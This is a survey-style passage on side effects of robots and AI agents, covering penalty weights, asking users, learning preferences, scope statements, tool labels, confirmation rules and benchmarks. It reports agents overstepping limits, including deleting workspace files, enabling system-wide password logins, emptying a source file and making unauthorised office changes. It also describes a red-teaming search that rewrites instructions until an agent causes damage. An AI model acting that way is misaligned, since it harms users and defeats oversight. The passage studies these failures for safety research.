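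It can also be hard to tell when the weight has become too low. Naiff and Goel note that an agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't. For example, a robot could pass every check in its first week while causing damage that only appears a year later.

In the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. For the neural network, they accepted any weight that kept at least 90% of the full reward. Unlike their 2018 method, this rule doesn't require a hidden score for side effects, so a designer could use it in practice. It works in the fourth row, where the highest weight that gets the mug delivered leads to plan C. In the third row, it gives a weight just below 0.3, at which the robot breaks the vase.

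### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati use a simple rule to update the weight after each step:

new β = old β + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, one harmful outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. If the cautious default action is harmless and a high enough weight always makes the agent choose it, the average harm over n steps is at most

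α + (k/η + 1)/n

where k is how far the initial weight lies below that level. The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, and the second term shrinks as n grows.

The test on software repairs used 300 real problems. A coding agent produced three possible repairs for each, and in about half the cases the researchers had the agent make the most thorough one harmful. The default was the least thorough repair, which was always harmless.

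| Setting | Harmful repairs chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |

Caution cost much more here than in the text game. Even the 20% target lost more than a third of the solved problems.

Suppose the robot repeats the errand under such a target, with a new vase each time, using relative reachability and a starting weight of 0. It breaks the first two vases, which raises the weight to 0.57. The weight then falls a little after every safe delivery until it drops below 0.4, and the robot breaks the 15th vase. From then on it breaks one vase in every 20. After 100 errands it has broken 7 vases, just within the bound of 7.3%.

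Starting with a higher weight would save the first two vases but not the later ones, because the system keeps lowering the weight until something breaks. That may be acceptable if the vases are cheap, but if the side effect were a fire, the owner would need a weight that stays high or a rule that forbids the action.

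## Learning from people which changes matter

A high penalty weight makes a robot more careful in general, but the robot still doesn't know whether anyone minds an open door. The owner of the office knows and could easily tell it. A robot can learn such preferences by asking, by studying how people have already arranged a room, by taking feedback on its actions, or by inferring what people took for granted when they gave the order. Each of these methods takes human effort or relies on assumptions about how people behave.

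### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the robot in the mug errand knows that it must spare the vase, so only the door is in doubt. The owner minds finding the door open with probability 0.3, and in that case the loss is 0.5. Closing the door takes one step, which costs 0.1, and interrupting the owner with a question costs 0.05. The average costs are:

- Leave the door open: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
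- Always close it: 0.10
- Ask, and close it only if the owner minds: 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08

The question is worth asking because the robot is uncertain whether the owner minds, and it would be worth asking at any penalty below 0.07. The robot would do better to close the door without asking if the probability that the owner minds were above 0.5, and to leave it open without asking if that probability were below 0.125.

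The robot can also use one answer for many errands. If it makes the same delivery 20 times and the owner's wishes stay the same, the average total cost is 0.65 if it asks once and 2 if it closes the door every time. But this assumes that the owner answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the average cost of asking on a single errand rises from 0.08 to 0.099, barely less than the 0.1 cost of closing the door without asking.

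### Choosing what to ask about

A robot in a real building could ask about hundreds of things, and it rarely knows how likely the user is to object to each change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a way to choose questions without those probabilities. The robot sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden to change until the user says otherwise.

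In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot works out the best plan for each combination of permissions the user might give. It doesn't need to ask about features that none of these plans change, which rules out one door and one box. The four relevant features give 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them.

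The robot may then ask a single question about k features. To compare questions, Zhang and colleagues use regret, which is how much better the robot could have done with a different question. The largest possible regret of a question Q is

max [V(π) − V(best safe plan after asking Q)]

Here π ranges over the best plans that change at most k unsure features, and V is the value of a plan. The calculation assumes that the user would allow exactly the changes in π, but that the robot learns only about those that Q covers. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

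Suppose delivery in the errand again gives a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, so plan A scores 0.6, plan B 0.4 and plan C 0.3. The robot knows that it may open the door if it closes it again, which makes plan C safe, and it may ask about one thing. If it asks whether it may leave the door open, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to break the vase, a regret of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed an open door, a regret of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. So the robot asks whether it may break the vase.

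The owner will almost certainly refuse, and the robot will have wasted its question because it ignored how likely the owner was to grant each permission. Even a rough guess would have led it to ask about the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. The method always found a question with the smallest possible regret, and it was faster than checking every question. A simpler method that built its question greedily often did as well when it could ask about only a few carpets. It did worse when the robot could ask about more carpets but still had to leave out many relevant ones.

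A badly chosen question does no damage here, because the robot still makes only changes it knows the user allows, so shortcuts are reasonable in larger problems. The later paper *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a safe plan. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops work, which is sensible for a side effect like a fire but excessive for one like a dirty carpet.

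### What the room already shows

A robot may be able to learn some of what people want before it asks them anything. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019). It assumes that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time the robot arrives, so the robot treats the starting state as evidence of what they want. The method uses a maximum causal entropy model, in which people tend to choose actions that serve their preferences, but not always the best ones.

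The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | room) ∝ P(room | preferences) × P(preferences)

Suppose people walk past the vase every day. The probability that somebody breaks it in any given week is 0.1 if they don't care about it and 0.01 if they do. The robot starts out thinking that both cases are equally likely. The probability that the vase survives 20 weeks is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, if people care, and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, if they don't. So if the robot sees that the vase is still intact after 20 weeks, it can be 87% sure that they care. After a single week it would have been only 52% sure.

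A penalty for departing from the starting state discourages changes to every feature of the room, including those nobody cares about. A robot can instead infer which features people value from the state of the room, since only some would have taken effort to maintain. But it needs to know how the room changes. A vase on a high shelf that nobody passes would be intact whether or not anyone valued it. A door with a spring is closed most of the time even if its owner would rather have it open, and a robot that didn't know about the spring could conclude that the owner had been closing it on purpose.

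The assumption about people also has to hold. It is more likely to hold in an office that the same people have used for years than in one they moved into yesterday, where boxes are in the corridor only because nobody has unpacked them.

### A penalty learned from feedback

Some side effects come to light only after the robot has started work. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, begin with a robot that does its task well but knows nothing about the damage it causes. It learns in three steps:

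1. It collects feedback about particular actions in particular states.
2. It trains a model to predict the penalty for actions and states it has no feedback on.
3. It plans again, putting the task first and the predicted penalty second.

If the task took strict priority, the robot would avoid harm only when choosing between plans that were equally good for the task. The user therefore sets a slack, the most task performance that the robot may give up. The robot then chooses the plan with the lowest penalty among those within the slack.

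To find the smallest slack that avoids all the harm, the program solves the task once as usual and once with every harmful action disabled, then takes the difference between the values of the two solutions. If no plan remains without those actions, harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

Suppose the robot in the errand has learned a penalty for leaving the door open and a much larger one for breaking the vase. Plan A takes 4 steps, so with a slack of 0 or 1 it is the only plan available. With a slack of 2, the robot can choose plan B, and with a slack of 3 it can choose plan C.

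Slack is easier to set than a penalty weight because it is measured in the same units as the task. An owner who can't say how many steps a vase is worth may still know that a delivery can take three steps longer. However, the robot will use all of its slack even if doing so reduces harm only slightly. It will also cause any harm, however great, that it can't avoid within the slack, so Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend the method only for side effects that people can tolerate.

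Researchers compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds. In one, a robot pushes a box across a floor and can dirty parts of it. In the other, a car splashes pedestrians if it drives through puddles too fast. A program gave the feedback in place of a person.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Scores randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact numbers |
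| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Treats mild and severe harm alike |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Misses mild harm |
| Correction | Watches, stops the robot and names a better action | Needs constant attention |
| Demonstration | Does the whole task a few times | Leaves out situations that never came up |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the harm a lot after 500 examples. Demonstrations worked better than no feedback but did not always minimize the harm, even in large numbers. When every route caused some harm, strict approval became less useful because the robot couldn't tell which route was the least bad.

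Avoiding all the harm typically added no more than 15% to the task cost, but giving the feedback may be a much greater burden for the person. A program can easily make five hundred judgements, but few people would make that many for a household robot, especially about isolated actions chosen at random. The robot also misinterprets some corrections, because it treats every action except the one the person named as unacceptable, although several others might have been fine.

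Robots can also learn from exploration. In these tests, a robot that explored in a simulator learned to avoid most of the same harm after a reasonable number of attempts. But someone still had to foresee the side effects in order to build penalties for them into the simulator.

### Questions about what people taught badly

People demonstrating a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a colleague. A robot that trusts every detail of the demonstration will wrongly learn that the mug's distance from the colleague doesn't matter.

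In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot directs its questions at such gaps. It starts with a list of features, such as the distance to the laptop or to a person, and represents the user's preferences as a weight on each feature. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to estimate which features the user taught well and which they neglected. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

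The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant features are near zero. It then shows the user pairs of possible movements and asks which is better. It models the answer as

P(choose A) = e^(w·φ(A)) / (e^(w·φ(A)) + e^(w·φ(B)))

where φ lists the features of a movement, and w holds their weights. Each time, the robot picks the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Since it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, most pairs differ in those. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the user to concentrate on that.

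In simulations, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference questions after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the teacher had neglected two features. The early questions matter most in practice because people will answer only a few.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people each answer ten questions per task about how a simulated arm should carry coffee. Both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. The researchers told the robot which feature the teaching had missed, so this part of the study doesn't test how well the method works when that feature is misidentified.

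But in simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers concerned only that feature, so they didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give it. A robot that asks only about the vase may learn that the vase matters but not how long a detour the owner would accept to save it.

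### What the person took for granted

A person can give a robot an incomplete goal because they misunderstand the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats the stated goal or reward as one the person chose for the robot they imagined, so the choice is evidence of what they expected to happen.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has mixed them up. Any reward that would lead the robot to safety if the person were right leads the real robot to the unsafe state. The person would reject any reward that worked on the real robot, because they would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. So the robot has no single "true" reward to discover. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead try to recover the person's expectation that the robot will end up in the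 safe state, which applies whichever switch is the safe one.

Their algorithm needs a model of the world as the person believes it to be. It finds all the plans that would be best in that world under the stated reward, and then compiles two lists:

- States that none of these plans visits. The person may want the robot to avoid them.
- States that every one of these plans visits. The person may want the robot to reach them.

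The robot then looks for a plan that, in the real world, avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask the person anything. Otherwise, it asks about the states that prevent such a plan, removes those the person doesn't care about, and tries again.

Suppose the owner thinks the robot is too wide to pass the table and that the door swings shut by itself. The owner imagines the robot going through the door, with the vase still whole and the door closed at the end. All states with a broken vase are therefore on the first list, and the robot rejects plan A even though nobody mentioned the vase. The list also includes states in which the mug has reached the desk and the door is open, which points to plan C.

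But the list contains much more than this, because it includes everything the owner failed to imagine, and many of those things are harmless. For example, the owner imagined the door shutting as soon as the robot was through, so the list includes the moment in plan C when the robot is on the far side and has not yet closed the door. The owner doesn't mind that moment, but the robot would have to ask whether it must avoid it. Such questions remove the harmless items from the list.

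Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, in which the person was wrong about obstacles, doors or terrain. It asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions per problem on average, and took less than four minutes even on the largest grids. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as a clue to one true reward. That method asked no questions, and its plans violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. They also tried Zhang and colleagues' method, treating every feature as uncertain. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because it had too many possible plans to compute.

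The algorithm guarantees that the robot's plan will meet the person's expectations, but only if the model of the person's beliefs and the answers are correct. In the tests, the researchers supplied both. Outside a test, a robot would have to learn that its owner thinks the robot is too wide for the gap, which may be harder than learning that the owner likes the vase.

Some people give the robot too much detail instead. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will still go to room 1201 and come back before handing over the medication. The paper's interface removes steps that a planner could infer from later ones, and lets users restore any that matter. It then asks users whether they care about each remaining action or only its result, and whether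 the order matters.

This should help with the unnecessary facts that people added in Rani and colleagues' comparison of goals and rewards. But a step that looks unnecessary may protect something. If the owner tells the robot to go through the door and then deliver the mug, a program could remove the first step because the delivery doesn't depend on it, even though that step saves the vase. The owner can restore the step, but only if they notice it's missing.

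### Hidden goals and language models

Language models might be good at guessing what people leave out, since they are trained on so much text about ordinary life, but they also tend to answer immediately instead of asking for clarification. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

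To test models on this kind of problem, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. Each full goal had two to six facts, some of which the researchers hid from the model. The imagined person also had false beliefs about the starting situation. The model received the remaining goal facts, both versions of the problem and the plan the person expected, and had to name the full goal. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every goal fact and no others.

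None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the prompts told them to name the goals, which makes this weaker evidence that they habitually fail to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered in place of a person. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers without and then with questions, for two wordings of the final prompt.

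| Domain | Gemma, first wording | Gemma, second wording | Qwen, first wording | Qwen, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog (delivering parcels) | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
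| Satellite (taking images) | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

Questions increased Gemma's Blocksworld score from 11% to 47% with the second wording, but lowered Qwen's Rovers score from 43% to 32%. They increased Gemma's average across the domains with both wordings. They lowered Qwen's average from about 29% to 24% with the first wording and barely changed it with the second.

One likely reason is that the answers led the models to add goals that nobody had. With the first wording, Qwen added unwanted facts to 11% of its answers without questions and to 36% with them. This mistake can be worse than leaving a goal out, because a robot would then make changes that nobody asked for.

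The simulated person caused some of the problems. It sometimes listed the hidden goals outright, so the model had nothing left to infer. At other times it gave wrong information, such as saying that the goal list in the problem file was complete. The results therefore depend as much on the simulated person's answers as on the model's questions.

The three models that completed the second experiment, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral-Small-24B, are small open models. The strongest systems of late 2026 might be considerably better at both asking questions and using the answers. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to check what a model concludes from a conversation before a robot acts on it, since a model can ask sensible questions and still end up with the wrong goal.

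### Changing the room instead

A robot can't learn some things by asking a person, because the person may not have thought of them. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps, imagining that it will use a watering can. The robot uses a hose instead, cold water shatters the hot lamps, and the sparks set the greenhouse on fire. The person didn't know that the robot could use a hose. Even if the robot had asked permission to use it, a person who hadn't thought about the lamps might well have said yes.

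A robot may also be unable to learn from a correct answer if its model leaves out a feature the answer depends on. When Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein removed the type of floor surface from their box-pushing robot's model, it learned less well. Pushing the box across a rug now looked identical to pushing it across bare floor, so the feedback seemed contradictory. Users also can't answer questions about features they don't understand, such as "feature 17". In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot's description of the world may not match the user's, and that finding descriptions people can understand is largely an open problem.

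In such cases people can change the room. If somebody moves the vase off the robot's route, plan A delivers the mug in four steps and breaks nothing, even if the robot's model doesn't include a vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot shows a person a few examples of how it does the task. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change that reduces it the most, after subtracting the effort or expense of making that change. The robot then plans again, and the person keeps the change only if the robot can still do its task well enough.

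In the box-pushing world, the simulated person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase to a corner. After seeing at most five of the robot's runs, the person found a change that prevented the damage without lengthening the robot's task. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24. In a driving world with potholes, considering four changes only reduced the harm, while considering all of them eliminated it after ten runs.

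Shaping requires someone who can predict what the robot will do and who controls the room. It also works best for a robot that repeats one task. A change that suits the delivery robot may get in the way of the cleaning robot, and the method doesn't account for this.

Sikes and colleagues let a program choose the changes. They measure the mismatch between person and robot by goal state divergence, which is the set of fluents that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces:

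(s_H \ s_R) ∪ (s_R \ s_H)

Here s_H is the set of fluents true in the expected state, and s_R is the set true in the actual state. If the owner in the errand expects the result of plan C, the divergence has one element after plan A (the vase), one after plan B (the door), and none after plan C.

The exact plan the person has in mind is unknown, so the program calculates the smallest and largest divergence between any plan the person might expect and any plan the robot might carry out. It uses an ordinary planner, which plans first as the person and then as the robot, and then compares the two final states one fluent at a time. The program then searches for the fewest changes to the starting situation that bring the smallest divergence to zero and the largest below a chosen limit.

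For an owner who expects plan C, the smallest divergence in the errand is already zero. The largest is 2, because some roundabout plan both breaks the vase and leaves the door open. Moving the vase to another room beforehand reduces the largest divergence to 1, since only the door can then end up differently.

On 25 problems from five planning domains, the search took about 4 seconds to 2 minutes on average. It was roughly 1.5 to 5 times as fast as a simpler search through possible changes. Like expectation alignment, it needs a model of what the person believes, but the researchers point out that one model may serve many tasks and several people.

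The largest divergence covers every plan that reaches the goal, including ones no sensible robot would choose, so the program may require more changes than necessary. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would make the watering can the easier choice. But the robot could still fetch the hose, so the program would require removing it altogether. The gardener who needs the hose in the afternoon would then have to bring it back.

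## Instructing and testing robots and agents that take plain-language orders

Many people now give robots and software agents their goals in ordinary sentences. The owner in the mug errand might type "bring the mug to my desk", and a language model then has to turn this into actions without a written goal condition or list of protected facts. The model fills in the missing conditions from its training, so it may well go around the vase even though the owner never mentioned it. But the owner can't see which conditions the model has filled in, and may discover a gap only when something breaks.

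### What a sentence leaves out

Someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but would rarely think to say so. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues give this example in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) and consider it infeasible to list every such common-sense constraint.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue the same about agents that operate a computer. A complete instruction would have to state every rule and expectation, and people use plain language to avoid that work. An order can omit a safety limit or give the agent more freedom than the agent can use safely. In one case, a user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent made the whole system easier to attack by turning on password logins system-wide.

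To find such failures, Jones and colleagues used a program that made small, innocent-looking changes to ordinary instructions and refined them until the agent did damage. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search succeeded from up to 72.5% of its starting points for operating-system tasks. Ordinary users would presumably encounter failures much less often, since they aren't searching for them.

Models infer some unstated conditions much better than others. In *IS-BENCH*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a simulated household robot, with a general reminder to consider hazards. GPT-4o handled 81.5% of the hazards that required an action after a step, such as turning off the stove after cooking, but only 16.7% of those that required one before a step, such as wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it. A model can infer that the stove is still on from the list of its own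 actions, but it has to notice the stain in a picture.

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reports a strange failure in Clawdbot, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. When the auditors told Clawdbot, using the language model MiniMax M2.1, to "protect the environment", it deleted some of the files in its workspace.

Hu and colleagues suggest that Clawdbot may have taken "environment" to mean its computing environment, where deleting files could count as tidying up. They also suggest that, because it keeps notes between tasks, a history of file operations probably made that reading more likely. Other vague orders, such as "help me make money", usually produced only general advice, so a user who had tried those first would have had little reason to expect the next one to delete anything.

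Clawdbot acted safely in about 59% of the audit's 34 test cases. It failed every case designed around an ambiguous instruction. In one, the user asked it to delete "the large files that are causing lag" from a folder where large files could also be important backups. The 0% score comes from one language model and only a few cases, because the 34 cases cover six kinds of risk.

### Stating what the agent may change

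One remedy is a scope statement, which lists what the agent may change. For the errand, the owner could write: "Take the mug to the desk. You may open the door if you close it again. Change nothing else, and ask me if that is impossible." Only plan C complies. Like a whitelist, the statement protects the vase without naming it. It also relies on the model's judgement, because a literal reading of "nothing else" would forbid using the battery.

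*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models doing simulated office work, defines a precise scope for each of its 201 tasks. Each scope lists the changes the user authorised, specifying the tool, action, object and fields. Permission to move one meeting does not extend to the whole series, and permission to answer a customer does not cover editing the related support ticket. The researchers used these lists only for scoring and did not show them to the models, so the study doesn't measure how much a written scope would help.

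IS-Bench gives some indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues gave the models a general reminder, an instruction to list the hazards before planning, or the exact safety conditions for the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and, after the semicolon, the percentage completed with every safety condition met.

| Model | General reminder | List hazards first | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
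| GPT-4o | 81.3; 33.8 | 53.8; 33.8 | 76.3; 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8; 42.5 | 75.0; 52.5 | 66.3; 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3; 38.8 | 56.3; 33.8 | 83.8; 66.3 |

Giving GPT-4o the exact conditions doubled its rate of safe completion, so it could follow many conditions that it had not identified on its own. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may need less help. Writing the conditions also required knowing the hazards, whereas whoever writes a scope statement only has to know what the task requires.

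A scope can also prevent damage that comes from an extra requirement. In an example from *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again on a second run. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the source file. An instruction that only the destination file may change would have ruled this out.

A scope statement doesn't help when the permitted action is itself dangerous. For example, permission to close a door also allows a robot to close it on a cat sitting in the doorway.

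### Labelling tools by what they do

A developer can label each of a software agent's tools by the kind of change it makes. Kovalenko and Redchych use four labels, each with its own rule.

| Label | What a call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
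| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The label depends on the consequences of a call. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients may read it before anyone can undo it. Each tool also has a marker showing whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once, and a list of the data it reads and changes. With this information, a program can replay an agent's calls and detect unconfirmed destructive calls, repeated writes, and changes to data the agent had not read, without needing another language model to judge them.

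The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark tools as read-only or destructive. But these labels are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found such labels widespread but too coarse to show exactly what a call does.

A robot's actions are harder to label because their effects depend on where they happen. In the errand, looking through the camera is a read, and opening the door is a write. Driving is usually harmless, but driving past the table breaks the vase. If the designer labels all driving as destructive, the robot has to ask before every trip, but if it is labeled as a write, the robot can carry out plan A without asking. A separate label for driving past the table would solve this, but the designer would have to know about the vase.

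### Training small agents on the labels

A model given labelled tools may still not act on the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore generated 2,988 office tasks with correct solutions. In these solutions, the agent asks before making destructive calls and reads data before changing it. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the solutions and on public examples of tool use, then tested it on new office tasks and on an online shop whose tools it had never seen. In one version of the training, they also put the labels into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names.

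| | Before training | After training | After training with visible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks solved | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| Shopping tasks solved | 74% | 83% | 84% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shopping tasks | 7 | 24 | 19 |

On the office tasks, training eliminated the unconfirmed deletions and messages. In the shop, the trained model solved more tasks but was also more likely to pay, cancel or request a refund without asking. It seems to have learned to ask before using tools with certain names, rather than before any irreversible action. Making the labels visible helped only slightly, and the drop from 24 to 19 could be chance.

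The same thing happened with three other small models, although their low counts before training are weaker evidence because they solved few shopping tasks. None of the trained versions of Qwen3-4B learned to ask which contact the user meant when two had the same name. A developer who adds a new tool to such an agent should therefore retest the agent, or have a program outside the model block any destructive call that the user has not confirmed.

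### Asking before irreversible steps

Developers can also tell a model to ask before acting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares two such instructions on 115 of its tasks. Under the confirmation rule, the agent had to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or anything that people outside the organisation would see. Under the preview rule, it had to list all its intended changes before making them.

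In 45 of these tasks, the user's request was ambiguous, and the agent was supposed to ask what the user meant before changing anything. The other 70 were clear. The study counts every ambiguous task as completed in its completion rates, so the last column covers only the clear tasks and is calculated from those rates.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with an unauthorised change | Clear tasks completed, out of 70 |
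|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 18.3% | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | Preview | 13.0% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | Confirmation | 5.2% | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Standard | 25.2% | 63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preview | 20.0% | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Confirmation | 12.2% | 47 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Standard | 24.3% | 67 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Preview | 13.0% | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Confirmation | 7.0% | 52 |

The confirmation rule cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the agents completed about a quarter fewer of the clear tasks. Part of this loss comes from the test setup, because nobody was there to answer questions and a run ended when the agent asked one. With a real user, many of those tasks would probably have needed only one more message to finish. The preview rule reduced completion less, but its effect on unauthorised changes was clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

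These rules were only text in the prompt, and the models sometimes broke them. The standard prompt already told them to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they often didn't. If the software that runs the tools required the user's approval, the models couldn't skip that step for any tool with the right label. The user would still have to read each request properly, which is less likely if there are dozens a day.

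### Holding changes back

Approving one step at a time can also miss harm that comes from several steps together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and sends the summary to the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they can reveal the key.

Cordon, the system in the paper, treats the whole task as one transaction, as a database does with a bank transfer:

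1. The agent changes a temporary copy of the files instead of the originals.
2. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each later file or message.
4. When the task is finished, Cordon checks all the changes together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's rules.
5. If they pass, it saves the files and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards the copy and blocks the outbox.

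Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks built to produce a violation. Without protection, the agent broke a rule in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing the file changes typically took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as it did without Cordon. The researchers chose both the risky tasks and the rules, so this result shows that Cordon works when the rules cover the danger.

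Cordon can't take back a message once it has released it. A robot has the same problem with most of its actions, because it can't try them on a temporary copy of the room. The closest substitute is to run the plan in a simulator first, but this protects the vase only if the simulator includes it. The robot can also do the reversible part of a plan and then stop for approval. In plan A, it could drive as far as the table and ask before going past.

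### Comparing the world before and after

These precautions can all fail, so a designer has to test the finished system. The usual test checks only whether the agent did what the user asked. In the errand, the mug reaches the desk under all three plans, so they all pass. A test for side effects needs a few more steps:

1. Record the state before the agent starts.
2. Run the agent and record the state afterwards.
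3. List every difference, and remove the ones the task required.
4. Classify what remains, for example as harmless, reversible or permanent.

| Plan | Success-only test | Differences left after removing the mug's move | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Vase broken, 4 points of battery used | Permanent damage, normal use |
| B | Pass | Door open, 6 points of battery used | Reversible, normal use |
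| C | Pass | 7 points of battery used | Normal use |

The comparison distinguishes the plans, but a person still has to decide whether an open door matters. The comparison also requires a better record than the robot's own model, which may have no variable for the vase, so a tester should photograph the room or use separate sensors. If other people are around, the tester also needs to know which changes they made.

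Comparing two states also misses temporary changes, such as the open door in plan C. IS-Bench deals with this by checking conditions at particular moments. If the robot puts the apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the final state looks fine, but the robot fails because the plate was dirty when the apple touched it.

For software agents, a tester can record every change as it happens. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines the unauthorised changes in a run as

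W \ (A ∪ B)

where W is the set of changes the agent made, A is the set the user authorised, and B covers minor bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after answering it. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a fault. Four of the eleven models in the study wrote the reply and then also added a comment to the support ticket about the same fault. A success-only test would pass them, while the comparison flags the comment. Some employers would welcome that comment, so the result depends on where the tester draws the boundary.

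A test also needs harmless control tasks, because an agent that refuses everything never causes a side effect. For the errand, the tester could use the same room with nothing on the route past the table, where refusing to deliver the mug would be needlessly cautious.

### Extra changes by office and coding agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* covers email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. The eleven models each attempted all 201 tasks once. The 45 ambiguous tasks again count as completed whatever the model did.

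| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an unauthorised change | Ambiguous tasks where it acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
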